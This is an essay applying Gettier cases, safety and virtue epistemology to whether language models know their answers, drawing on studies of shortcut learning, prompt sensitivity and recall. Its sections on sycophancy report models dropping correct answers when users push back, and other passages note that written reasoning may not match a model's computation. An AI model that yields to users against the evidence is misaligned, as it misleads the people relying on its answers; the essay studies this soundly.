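Intervening luck can easily arise when a question takes two steps to answer. Suppose someone asks a model which currency people use in the country whose capital is Ngerulmud. The country is Palau, and the currency is the US dollar. The model writes that Ngerulmud is the capital of Micronesia and that Micronesia uses the US dollar, so it answers the US dollar. Micronesia does use the US dollar, but its capital is Palikir. The model made this mistake because a normally accurate online atlas had swapped the two capitals, and other websites had copied the error.

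Whether this is a Gettier case depends on four conditions:

1. **Truth.** The answer is true, since people in Palau do use the US dollar.
2. **Belief.** Assume that the model has at least a thin belief, one that represents the answer as true. Its written reasoning may not match its computation, so suppose also that researchers alter its activations to make it treat Ngerulmud as the capital of Fiji. The answer changes to the Fijian dollar, which suggests that it did depend on the step about Micronesia.
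3. **Justification.** The model names capitals correctly 98% of the time and has learned them from mostly accurate sources, which should satisfy a reliabilist. An internalist may accept the written reasoning as a reason that the model has. In that case, the model is as well placed as a person who trusted the same atlas.
4. **Luck.** The answer is right only because Palau and Micronesia share a currency. If the atlas had swapped the capitals of Palau and Fiji, the same process would have produced a wrong answer.

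On these assumptions, the model has a justified true belief that is not knowledge.

A correct answer reached through a false step is only luck if the answer depends on that step. In a variation on one of Gettier's cases, Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. She is wrong about the Ford, but she is in Barcelona with Brown, so she knows that the whole statement is true. A model might also have learned from travel websites that visitors to Ngerulmud pay in US dollars. If it still answered correctly after researchers removed the step about Micronesia, it would have a good basis for its answer despite the mistake.

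Some philosophers think that even an essential mistake can be harmless. Peter Klein describes a man who believes he has an appointment on Monday because he remembers his secretary telling him so on Friday. In fact the secretary told him on Thursday. Klein thinks the man still knows about the appointment, though this is controversial. If Klein is right, a small error in a model's chain of thought need not prevent the model from knowing the answer. The error about Micronesia is more serious, because it leads the model to answer a question about the wrong country.

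A user who sees only the final answer may be in a Gettier case as well. The model's record gives her good reason to believe the answer, but it is correct only by luck. If she reads the reasoning and knows that Palikir is the capital of Micronesia, she can catch the mistake in it.

### Two systems that were right for the wrong reasons

In the Palau case, a generally good method goes wrong once, but sometimes the method itself is at fault. Grote and colleagues call it shortcut learning when a model achieves high accuracy by relying on features that do not reliably predict the right answer in other settings. Two studies of older systems show how this can happen.

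Several groups reported that neural networks could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital, while the 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites, so any consistent difference between the two collections perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

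The networks did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then changed details of the images that have nothing to do with the disease. X-rays usually carry a small marker showing left or right, and its style differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the network's odds of Covid fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size nearly always had less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

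A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection of Covid X-rays. It found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had put together. Whether a model can use such shortcuts therefore seems to depend largely on how people assemble its training data.

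The other study, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), examined systems that classify whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by understanding the sentences, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. But the word-overlap rule also leads to the wrong answer that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

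McCoy and colleagues wrote 30,000 sentence pairs from templates to find out which method the systems were using. Simple rules such as word overlap gave the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The researchers tested four systems, including BERT, all of which had scored well on an ordinary test. The systems were almost always right where the rules worked, but they usually scored below 10% where the rules failed, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

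Among the training pairs to which it applied, the word-overlap rule gave the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so it was right 89% of the time. A reliabilist who measured only those cases might call its answers justified. But when BERT was right about the judge and the actor, it probably hadn't used the fact that made the answer right, which was who paid whom.

### Sums, symphonies and wrong explanations

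More recent language models also use simple rules, but this doesn't always make their answers lucky. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, including two versions of Llama 3, complete sums such as "226 − 68 =". It found that the models combined many small rules, which it called a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a general method like the one children learn at school or a memorised table of answers. For example, one unit in the network became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more probable.

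In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers. Of these units, 91% matched a recognisable rule. Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still got most of these sums right, partly because other rules supported the right answer.

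When these rules lead to the right answer, they do so because of facts about the numbers, which makes them unlike the markers on the X-rays. The answer to 226 − 68 does lie between 150 and 180. It also ends in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a rule about remainders after division by 3 would pick out 158. People check sums in much the same way, by looking at the rough size and the last digit. The models' rules were patchy, and the models sometimes made mistakes because the rules gave the right number too little support. The study tested models without written reasoning, so it doesn't show how newer models do arithmetic when they write out their working.

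Two-step questions are more open to lucky shortcuts. A model could correctly guess from the title that the composer of *Finlandia* was born in Finland, without recalling that Sibelius wrote it. The same shortcut would give the wrong answer for the "Italian" Symphony, whose composer, Mendelssohn, was born in Hamburg. To test whether a model works through both steps, testers should therefore include questions where the obvious clue is misleading.

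*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes another possible form of luck, in which an AI system acts correctly but explains its action incorrectly. It compares this to Gettier cases because the explanation is disconnected from whatever produced the success. But a wrong explanation alone doesn't make a success lucky. Epistemologists often discuss a chicken-sexer who reliably tells male chicks from female ones but can't give reasons for her judgements. Making up a false explanation wouldn't make her judgements any more accidental. Similarly, a model that does sums with a set of heuristics might claim to have used the method taught in school, but its answer could still have a sound basis. By contrast, the false step about Micronesia matters because the model's answer depends on it.

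### Can an accurate model fail to give its users knowledge?

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that high accuracy is not enough to make a model trustworthy. By trusting a model, he means accepting what it says without looking into the matter further. His argument has three steps:

1. People should accept a claim in this way, and act on it, only if they are in a position to know that it is true.
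2. Knowledge requires being right for the right reason, in a way that would not easily have gone wrong.
3. An accurate model may be right for the wrong reason, so its users may have justified true beliefs without having knowledge.

Vandenburgh compares this to reading a stopped clock, but notes that the clock reader's method is good and only the clock is faulty, whereas a Covid detector that relies on the position of a patient's shoulders depends on luck even when it is working as usual. He therefore thinks such cases may be closer to beliefs based only on statistics, such as blaming a bus company for a crash because it runs most of the city's buses. High accuracy can be easy to achieve in such cases. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time without using any information about the patients.

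Using an irrelevant feature does not always prevent knowledge, however. Vandenburgh imagines a tiny model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 as well, and calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*.

The model answers "1" if *z* is greater than 0.5 and "0" otherwise. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0, and when *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3, so it is always right. A tool for explaining models would reasonably report that *y* affected the calculation, but *y* can never make the answer wrong.

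He also gives a medical version of the fake barns example. A detector that can't tell SARS from Covid may work well where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct Covid diagnosis would not give doctors knowledge, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. The same problem could affect people who see a genuine photograph on a website full of AI-generated ones.

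The first step of Vandenburgh's argument is the most doubtful, because people often act reasonably without knowledge. A doctor can isolate a patient who probably has Covid while waiting for a test result. The argument is more convincing when a doctor treats the model's diagnosis as final and cancels the test.

His conclusion is about what users know, not what the model knows, and users can make up for a model's weaknesses. A doctor who learns that the detector confuses SARS with Covid can test for SARS separately and so know what the patient has, even though the detector hasn't changed.

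### When is a shortcut just a cue?

People use shortcuts too. A birdwatcher who sees a distant bird over the sea may take it for a gull partly because of where it is. Vandenburgh considers the answers of image classifiers that rely on the same cue unsafe, because they would also call a warbler a gull if the warbler appeared in front of the same water. But gulls are often near water for a reason, and he acknowledges that one could take habitat into account. If a cue works wherever someone uses it, it seems unfair to call their correct answers lucky.

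This reply is good, but it applies only to some shortcuts. Grote and colleagues point out that, outside the clearest cases, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a statistical pattern makes a model more or less robust. It helps to ask why the cue and the right answer occur together. The X-ray markers correlated with Covid only because researchers had combined two collections of images, so there was no reason to expect the link to hold in a hospital. The rules about last digits and rough size, however, hold for all whole numbers.

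Many cues are only partly reliable. The largest city is the capital in most countries, including France and Japan, but not in Australia or Turkey. A model that always named the largest city would be right about France and wrong about Australia. The answer "Canberra" is therefore better evidence than "Paris" that a model has learned which city is the capital.

Even a cue that works everywhere can mislead users. DeGrave and colleagues note that a network might work out a patient's sex from an X-ray and use it to predict Covid, if the disease were more common in one sex. This could make its predictions more accurate in every hospital. But doctors also take sex into account, and one who treated the network's answer as separate evidence would be counting the same fact twice.

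## Would the model still be right if the prompt or the facts had been different?

The person who read 9:12 from a stopped clock was right, but a few minutes later the same clock would have misled her. Many philosophers think this is why she did not know the time. They hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have been mistaken had things been slightly different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes two precise versions of this idea.

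Robert Nozick proposed the *sensitivity* condition in 1981. Someone knows *p* by a certain method only if she would not have believed *p* by that method had *p* been false. With B(*p*) for "the thinker believes *p*",

¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*).

The boxed arrow means "if … were true, then … would be true". Philosophers evaluate such a statement by considering the possible situations most like the actual one.

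The *safety* condition runs the other way. In Ernest Sosa's version, if the thinker were to believe *p* by the same method, *p* would be true:

B(*p*) □→ *p*.

In other words, she could not easily have believed *p* falsely. Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow no false beliefs in close situations, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few, as long as none occur in the closest ones.

A case of Goldman's shows that a belief can be sensitive without being safe. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show the correct figure, 38°C. If her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But it is not safe, because she could easily have read a wrong figure from the thermometer and believed it.

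### Twenty ways to ask one question

One can test whether a model's answer is safe by asking the unchanged model the same question in many slightly different ways and counting the wrong answers. Refusals don't count as errors, because a belief can be safe even if it could easily not have been formed. For example, someone who sees a car coming has a safe belief about it even if she could easily have been looking at a squirrel instead.

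Sosa's formula needs a small change before it fits this test. The belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia is true however the question is worded, so by Sosa's formula it would be safe even if the model usually answered "Sydney". Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, proposes that a belief is safe if the thinker could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. On that version, each "Sydney" answer counts against the belief's safety.

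Here are invented results for 20 variants of the question about Australia's capital:

| What changes | Variants | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| English wording | 8 | 0 |
| Language | 4 | 1 (in Faroese) |
| Order of the answer options | 3 | 0 |
| Irrelevant text before the question | 3 | 1 (after a paragraph about the Sydney Opera House) |
| Nothing, but the program samples again | 2 | 0 |

If all 20 variants count as close, the answer is unsafe by Williamson's standard but safe by Pritchard's, as long as the two failures are not among the closest variants. If only English questions without added text count as close, the answer is safe by both standards. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that neither Nozick nor Williamson gave a precise measure of closeness. Williamson even holds that one may have to decide whether someone knows something before one can tell whether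 her belief is safe, which doesn't help a tester who is trying to find out whether the model knows.

The verdict also depends on what counts as the same method. If the method is "answering from what the model learned in training", all 20 variants use it. If every prompt is a separate method, only the repeated samples matter. Safety is then too easy to achieve, because a model that always chose its most probable token would be safe whenever it was right. This is the generality problem again, and safety theorists have no agreed solution to it either.

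A sampled answer could always have been wrong, because a language model gives every token some probability, however tiny. Williamson answers a similar worry about beliefs about the future by saying that an event with a non-zero chance need not happen in any close situation. A tester still has to choose a cut-off for the error rate, and 20 variants are too few to test a strict one. A model that fails on one variant in ten would answer 20 independent variants without a mistake about 12% of the time.

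It may be better to ask how much the prompt or the facts can change before the model makes errors. Keith DeRose suggested in 1995 that a person's epistemic position is stronger the more the situation could differ from the actual one with her belief still matching the truth. On that view, the model in the table is in a strong position on Canberra, though not the strongest possible.

### What rewording does to real models

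For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues wrote 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations. "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___", for example, express the same relation. BERT-large gave matching answers to 61.1% of such pairs. It was right on at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, but on every wording for only 29.5%. The researchers had made the task easier by limiting the model to suitable answers, such as the names of television networks. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that consistency was considerably lower in other languages than in English.

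With negation, models had the opposite problem: they gave the same answer when it should have changed. Elazar and colleagues report that two studies from around the same time, one of which added negations to the LAMA sentences, found that models tended to assert both a fact and its negation.

Those models are now old, but newer ones are also sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three models lost, on average, under the most harmful change of each type.

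| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and the like | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra symbols or spaces around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models, both from 2025, handled extra symbols and added context far better than the small Llama model did, but typos still made them perform worse. The models had to reply with only a letter, and GPT-5 did very little reasoning first, so these figures may understate what it can do.

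Drops in average accuracy can hide how many individual answers changed. If a change in wording spoils ten correct answers in a hundred and corrects four wrong ones, accuracy falls by only six points. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measured how much the results varied for each question. If a model is right on a share *p* of the variants of a question, the variance for that question is

*p*(1 − *p*).

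The variation within a question is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and highest, at 0.25, if it is right half the time. For the invented Canberra results, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For some models, variation within questions made up as much as half of all the variation in the scores. Some of this within-question variation may come from sampling, because the researchers ran each variant only once.

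### Sums, primes and spies

Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem, unlike rewording it, creates a new problem with a different answer. But such changes are needed to test mathematical knowledge. It is a necessary truth that 12 × 13 = 156, so any belief in it automatically meets Sosa's safety condition, and there is no case in which to test sensitivity because it could not have been false. Pritchard's example is Mathema, who forms this belief by luck when a broken calculator that displays numbers at random shows 156.

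Ball's version of safety handles the case of Mathema, who could easily have believed that the answer was 157. Sam is a harder case. His calculator labels every number prime, and he enters a random number that happens to be prime. He could not easily have believed a false answer to "Is this number prime?", because the calculator would always label that number prime. Ball suggests that the relevant question may be "Which numbers are prime?", which Sam could easily have answered wrongly, but admits that he has no exact rule for choosing the question.

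Villuri and colleagues' small model, which answered "yes" to every logic question, behaved like Sam's calculator. Rewording a valid argument would not have revealed this problem, but replacing it with an invalid one did. We again have to judge how far the replacement may differ from the original. For example, a child who can subtract three-digit numbers knows that 226 − 68 = 158, even if she would make mistakes with 30-digit numbers.

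Zhao (2021), in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, argues that no choice of related beliefs gives the right verdict in every case. He compares two stories:

- **Roger** believes whatever his friend Novak tells him about MI6, the British intelligence service. Novak is a reliable informant on every topic but one. He wrongly thinks that MI6 keeps brains alive in vats, and to hide this he tells Roger that it doesn't. Roger's belief is true only because Novak's lie cancels out Novak's mistake.
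- **Stella**, a creationist teacher, tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, but she has taken it from reliable sources, and her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches.

Zhao thinks that Stella's pupils know the fact about evolution, but that Roger doesn't know the fact about MI6. Yet Roger's belief looks safe, because he could not easily have been told anything false about MI6. It is unsafe only if we also count a related false belief he could easily have formed, that Novak believes what he says. But Stella's pupils could just as easily have formed the same false belief about her, so their belief would then be unsafe too. Whether or not we count these related beliefs, we get one of the two stories wrong.

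A defender of safety could reply that safety is only one requirement for knowledge and that Roger fails another. That reply is consistent, but it makes safety less appealing, because safety was supposed to explain why lucky beliefs are not knowledge. Roger's story also shows that rewording a question can fail to reveal a model's mistake. A model that confuses Palau with Micronesia may answer "the US dollar" however one asks about Palau's currency, because both countries use it.

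Stella's pupils can learn a fact from her even if she doesn't believe it, just as someone can learn the temperature from a thermometer. A model's users may also be able to learn facts from it that it doesn't believe.

### Facts that change after training

If Australia had chosen another city as its capital, books and websites would have named that city, and a model trained on them would presumably have learned to name it too. In this respect the model's answer is sensitive to the fact. But if Australia moved its capital after the model's training ended, the weights would stay the same and the model would still answer "Canberra".

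*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) draws a similar distinction between derivative and live answerability. A model's answers have derivative answerability when they inherit the effects of checks and corrections that people made before training. Live answerability requires a way for a new discrepancy to affect what the model produces now, which a model lacks if it has no search or other current source of information.

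It is unclear which of the two counterfactuals Nozick's condition involves. If Australia's capital had moved yesterday, the model's belief would be insensitive to the change, but so would that of a geography teacher who has been hiking without a phone for a week. Surely she still knows that Canberra is the capital. If so, the model's insensitivity to this hypothetical change doesn't show that it lacks knowledge either.

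Safety gives a more plausible result, because it depends on how easily the fact could have changed since training. As a rough guide, suppose that facts of a certain kind last *L* years on average and change at random. The chance that such a fact is unchanged *t* years after training is then

e^(−*t*/*L*).

If facts change at a constant rate, the chance that a fact is still true after two years is 96% for facts that last 50 years on average, 82% for those that last ten, and 37% for those that last two. An old model may therefore still know which city is the capital of Australia but not who holds the world record in a sport where records fall every two years, even if its answer about the record happens to be correct.

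Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back to Astana in 2022. A model trained only on texts from 2018 would give the right name today, but only by luck, because it would have given the same answer while the city was called Nur-Sultan. A user who knows when a model's training ended can at least judge whether such a fact might have changed since then.

### Answers that give way under pressure

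Models also sometimes abandon correct answers when users disagree, which researchers call a form of sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions that a model "demonstrably knows", meaning it answered them correctly both before and after the options were swapped. When the user disagreed without suggesting another answer, Llama-3.1-8B changed 38.6% of these answers, Mistral-7B 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B 0.8%.

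Suggesting a particular wrong answer can have a larger effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested this with the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. Post-trained models adopted X on 12–52% of the items they knew when the sentence came with the question, and on 61–100% of all items when it came as a reply to their own answer. Several models gave up firmly held answers just as readily as less firmly held ones, so the study describes their behaviour as compliance rather than a response to evidence. Qwen2.5, however, gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

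*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of questioning a model's answer from the effect of supplying another one. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice, asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected only two answers, while stating the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the phrasing. Stating a plausible wrong answer also turned many correct answers into wrong ones. A challenge that offered no alternative, such as "I think that's wrong", made correct answers wrong but hardly ever corrected wrong ones. So when these models changed an answer after a challenge, they do not seem to have checked it and found a mistake.

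Whether such reversals make the original answer unsafe is debatable. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* recounts the philosopher's discussion of someone who can see that a man is sitting. Had the man been standing, a liar might have told her that he was sitting. This doesn't undermine her knowledge, because believing the liar would have been a different method from looking. Likewise, a model that adopts a user's wrong answer may be relying on the user's word rather than on what it learned in training. But this defence doesn't apply when a user challenges the model's answer without offering another.

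The studies above used small open models, but the strongest models are often sycophantic too. *FIGS* (2026) found this in longer conversations with eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. All eight became less sycophantic when a system prompt told them to prioritise accuracy.

### Does the model not know, or not say?

An instruction to prioritise accuracy contains no information about the question, so if it restores a correct answer, the model probably had the information all along. But the gain can be modest. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) gave models questions along with a user's false belief, and an instruction against sycophancy raised Qwen's share of correct answers by at most 7.2 percentage points.

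*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) provides better evidence that models can fail to express what they know. It tested reasoning models over eight turns of pushback. In the models that reasoned well, the most common failure was that the chain of thought kept reaching the correct option while the final answer changed to a wrong one. If the reasoning shows what the model believes, the models did not come to believe the wrong answer in these cases. Safety is a condition on beliefs, so these wrong answers would not count against it. But a chain of thought may not reflect the computation behind the answer, and it is not obvious that the reasoning reveals the model's belief any better than the answer does.

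This explanation can't cover every error, because if any wrong answer could count as a failure of expression, no test could ever show that a model lacks knowledge. The explanation needs separate support, such as correct reasoning or correct answers to nearly all the other variants. The model with 18 right answers out of 20 has that support, so it is reasonable to say that it knows the capital but answers wrongly in Faroese. A model that switches between Canberra and Sydney with every rewording lacks that support, and it is doubtful whether it has a settled belief about the capital at all.

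When small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer, users may not gain knowledge from it even if the model has that knowledge. Vandenburgh applies the safety condition to people who rely on a model's output. A user who asks a chatbot for a fact could easily have worded her question differently or mentioned a wrong guess. If either would have led her to believe a false answer, her belief is unsafe. She can lower the risk by not suggesting an answer. Repeating the question is a poor check, since Tran's models usually repeated their mistakes. Getting the same answer to different wordings doesn't show that it's right either. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation, and it was perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time.

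## Is a correct answer the model's own achievement?

Pritchard imagines a man named Temp who reads the temperature of his room from a broken thermometer whose readings go up and down at random. A helper hidden in the room controls the heating and, whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are therefore always true, and they are also safe, meaning that he could not easily have believed anything false. Yet Pritchard denies that Temp knows the temperature, because the helper changes the room to match Temp's beliefs, and Temp's own abilities play no part in making them true.

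Pritchard concludes that knowledge requires ability as well as safety. Virtue epistemology defines knowledge through ability, as belief that is true because of the knower's competence or intellectual character. On this view, a model that correctly answers "Canberra" would know the capital of Australia only if its own competence explained why it was right.

### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa, who introduced modern virtue epistemology in 1980, compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, he assesses both in three ways:

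- A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target.
- It is *adroit* if it manifests the archer's skill.
- It is *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit.

Suppose one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the wind rather than skill explains why it hit the target. Similarly, a belief is accurate if it is true and adroit if it comes from intellectual competence. The person who read the right time from a stopped clock had an accurate and adroit belief, but it was not apt because it was true by coincidence.

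Sosa calls apt belief *animal knowledge*. *Reflective knowledge* also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. If K stands for animal knowledge and K⁺ for reflective knowledge, then

K⁺(*p*) ↔ K(K(*p*)).

Sosa has since added higher grades of knowledge, in which the thinker's view of her own competence guides what she believes. Brogaard's *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* gives the example of someone who judges at dusk that an object is a car but does not judge its colour, because she knows how easily dark blue looks black. A model does not need such a view of its own competence to have animal knowledge of Australia's capital.

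An apt belief need not be safe. An archer's hit is still her achievement even if a rival nearly drugged her before the contest. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains that since 2021 Sosa has credited reflective knowledge even to Barney, who happened to look at the only real barn among fakes. On Sosa's view, a model could know the capital when asked in English even if it would have answered wrongly in Faroese.

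### What would a model's competence be?

Sosa defines a competence as a disposition that would make success at least highly likely in normal conditions. One could apply its three parts to a language model as follows.

| Part | Recognising a car by sight | Recalling a capital city |
|---|---|---|
| Seat: the underlying skill | Eyesight | Whatever in the weights links countries to their capitals |
| Shape: the performer's current state | Awake, sober, wearing glasses | A low sampling temperature |
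| Situation: the surroundings | Good light, a clear view | A clear question in a language common in the training data |

According to Sosa, conditions count as normal partly because a society values good performance in them. People test eyesight in good light because that is mostly when they rely on it. By the same reasoning, typing errors are normal conditions for a chatbot because users often make them, so a model that fails on them is less competent. This gives testers some guidance on which prompts to include, but it also makes what a model knows depend partly on what people want from it.

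Philosophers also disagree about how reliable a competence has to be. John Turri argues that achievements in general don't require reliability. For example, a novice archer who hits the target once in ten attempts may owe that hit to her skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 80% of people in his surveys attributed knowledge to someone relying on sight or memory, whether that person was right 90% of the time or only 10%. If Turri is right, a model that can recall only a few obscure capitals may still know those few, so it matters a great deal whether a particular correct answer came from recall.

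### Recall or a good guess?

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored this fact about the author, or it may have gone by her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for differences inside the network between such cases. For GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, they collected four kinds of completion:

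- **Exact recall:** correct answers about well-known subjects that stayed stable when the wording changed, with no telltale cue such as a revealing name.
- **Heuristics:** stable answers about invented people, whom the models could not have read about.
- **Guesswork:** answers of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that were not stable across wordings.
- **Ordinary text:** continuations that did not state a fact of this kind.

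The researchers then used causal tracing, the method Kevin Meng and colleagues had used to locate stored facts. Only exact recall depended clearly on the site Meng's group had identified, the middle layers at the end of the subject's name. Guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt. In another test on GPT-2 XL, the researchers blocked information from the subject's name before it reached the point of prediction. The answer's probability fell by about 80% for recalled facts, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. A small classifier given only the tracing results correctly identified the kind of completion 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

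Correct answers alone would not have revealed these differences. Meng and colleagues treated 1,209 statements as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these completions probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

However, the study's recall cases involve famous subjects and its heuristic cases involve invented ones, so some of the difference may reflect how familiar the names were rather than how the model reached its answer. The models are also small and old by current standards.

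Still, this is the sort of evidence needed to judge aptness. GPT-2 XL's success came from a competence for facts about Lindgren if it recalled her birthplace, but from an ability to guess where people are from if it guessed from her name. A very reliable version of that second ability might even produce apt beliefs. Tracing can help identify which ability produced an answer, but it can't establish whether that ability is good enough for knowledge.

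### Are developers the hidden helper?

Developers also intervene to make a model's answers correct, but they do it by changing the model, whereas Temp's helper changes the room's temperature to match the thermometer. A closer parallel to Temp would be a museum chatbot that tells visitors the doors close at six when they close at five. If the staff start closing at six to avoid complaints, the chatbot's answer becomes dependably true, but the staff deserve the credit.

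Correcting a model during training resembles teaching. Once a pupil has learned from her teacher that the capital of Turkey is Ankara, she can give the answer without help, and so can a model whose weights have changed in the right way. If the developers instead left the weights alone and added a filter that replaced wrong answers before users saw them, the whole system might be competent, but the model would not be.

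Some corrections may also be too narrow to give a model an ability. Pritchard holds that an ability must be reliable and must fit in with the thinker's other ways of forming beliefs. Alvin, in his example, fails this test because his belief that he has a brain lesion, though correct, is caused by the lesion itself. If engineers insert a fact by editing a model's weights and related answers don't change, the result looks rather like Alvin's belief. A user could still learn from the model's answer, just as a visitor who knew about the hidden helper could sensibly ask Temp for the temperature.

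### Credit for what other people wrote

Most of what a model could know about capital cities comes from human writers, so perhaps those writers deserve the credit for its correct answers. Jennifer Lackey raised the same problem about people in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007). In her example, Morris arrives at a railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city well, tells him it is two blocks east, and he believes her. Morris seems to know where the tower is, but his belief is true mainly because she knows the city.

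In 2009 Lackey presented this as a dilemma for anyone who says that knowers deserve credit for their true beliefs:

1. If a knower's own abilities must be the main explanation of why her belief is true, Morris doesn't know where the tower is. Nor do people know much else that they learn from others.
2. If a smaller contribution is enough, people in Gettier cases also qualify, because they used good eyesight or good reasoning too.

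Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit, as a quarterback does for a touchdown pass whose success also depends on his team. John Greco treats such knowledge as a joint achievement of speaker and hearer. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows at all, because it would be improper for him to flatly tell the next tourist where the tower was. Riggs also distinguishes deserving praise for a success from having it attributable to you, and says that knowledge requires only attributability. For example, a chess grandmaster who effortlessly beats her nine-year-old son deserves no praise, but the win is still attributable to her.

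Sosa and Greco explain how Morris can share the credit, but not why sharing it is enough for knowledge in his case and not in a Gettier case. Pritchard has a better answer, because he doesn't use credit to exclude luck. On his view, a person knows something if her true belief is safe and her abilities deserve significant credit for her success, even if someone else contributed more. The safety condition excludes Gettier cases, and the weaker credit condition allows knowledge from testimony.

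The first half of the dilemma gives no special reason to deny that models know things. Few people have checked for themselves that Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau, so if the credit belongs entirely to geographers, most people don't know it either. On Pritchard's view, the question is whether a model contributes enough to its correct answer. Jenny, his version of Morris, would have asked someone else if the first person she met had been obviously mad, and would have been cautious about a vague or shifty answer. A model in pretraining has no such choice, because it learns to predict false sentences as well as true ones. People filter much of its training data, and they deserve the credit for that.

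A model does more than copy a correct answer from its training text. It has to retain the fact among trillions of words, connect it to different ways of asking, and give it more weight than conflicting claims. That seems a substantial contribution, though it is closer to good memory than to good judgement about sources. The question of who deserves credit matters less when a model works out the answer to a new sum, since no writer supplied that answer.

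Even these abilities can belong to the model, although the developers' training procedure created them. A related case in Lackey's paper might suggest otherwise. If people had innate knowledge, evolution would be the main explanation of why their beliefs were true, and it seems odd to give them the credit. But evolution also produced human eyesight, and people still get credit for what they see.

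### Motives, functions and truth

Linda Zagzebski thinks that good eyesight and memory are not virtues at all. For her, a virtue is a deep and lasting excellence that a person acquires, and it includes a characteristic motive as well as reliable success. Philosophers call this approach *responsibilist*, in contrast to Sosa's focus on reliable abilities. According to Brogaard, Zagzebski's definition of knowledge has three conditions:

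1. The person is disposed to have a motive that belongs to an intellectual virtue, such as delight in discovering the truth.
2. She reaches a true belief by acting on that motive.
3. She does what someone with the virtue would probably do in the same circumstances.

She does not need to have the virtue already, and Zagzebski allows that young children and animals can have a lower grade of knowledge. But a model without motives would still fail the first two conditions, however careful its answers looked.

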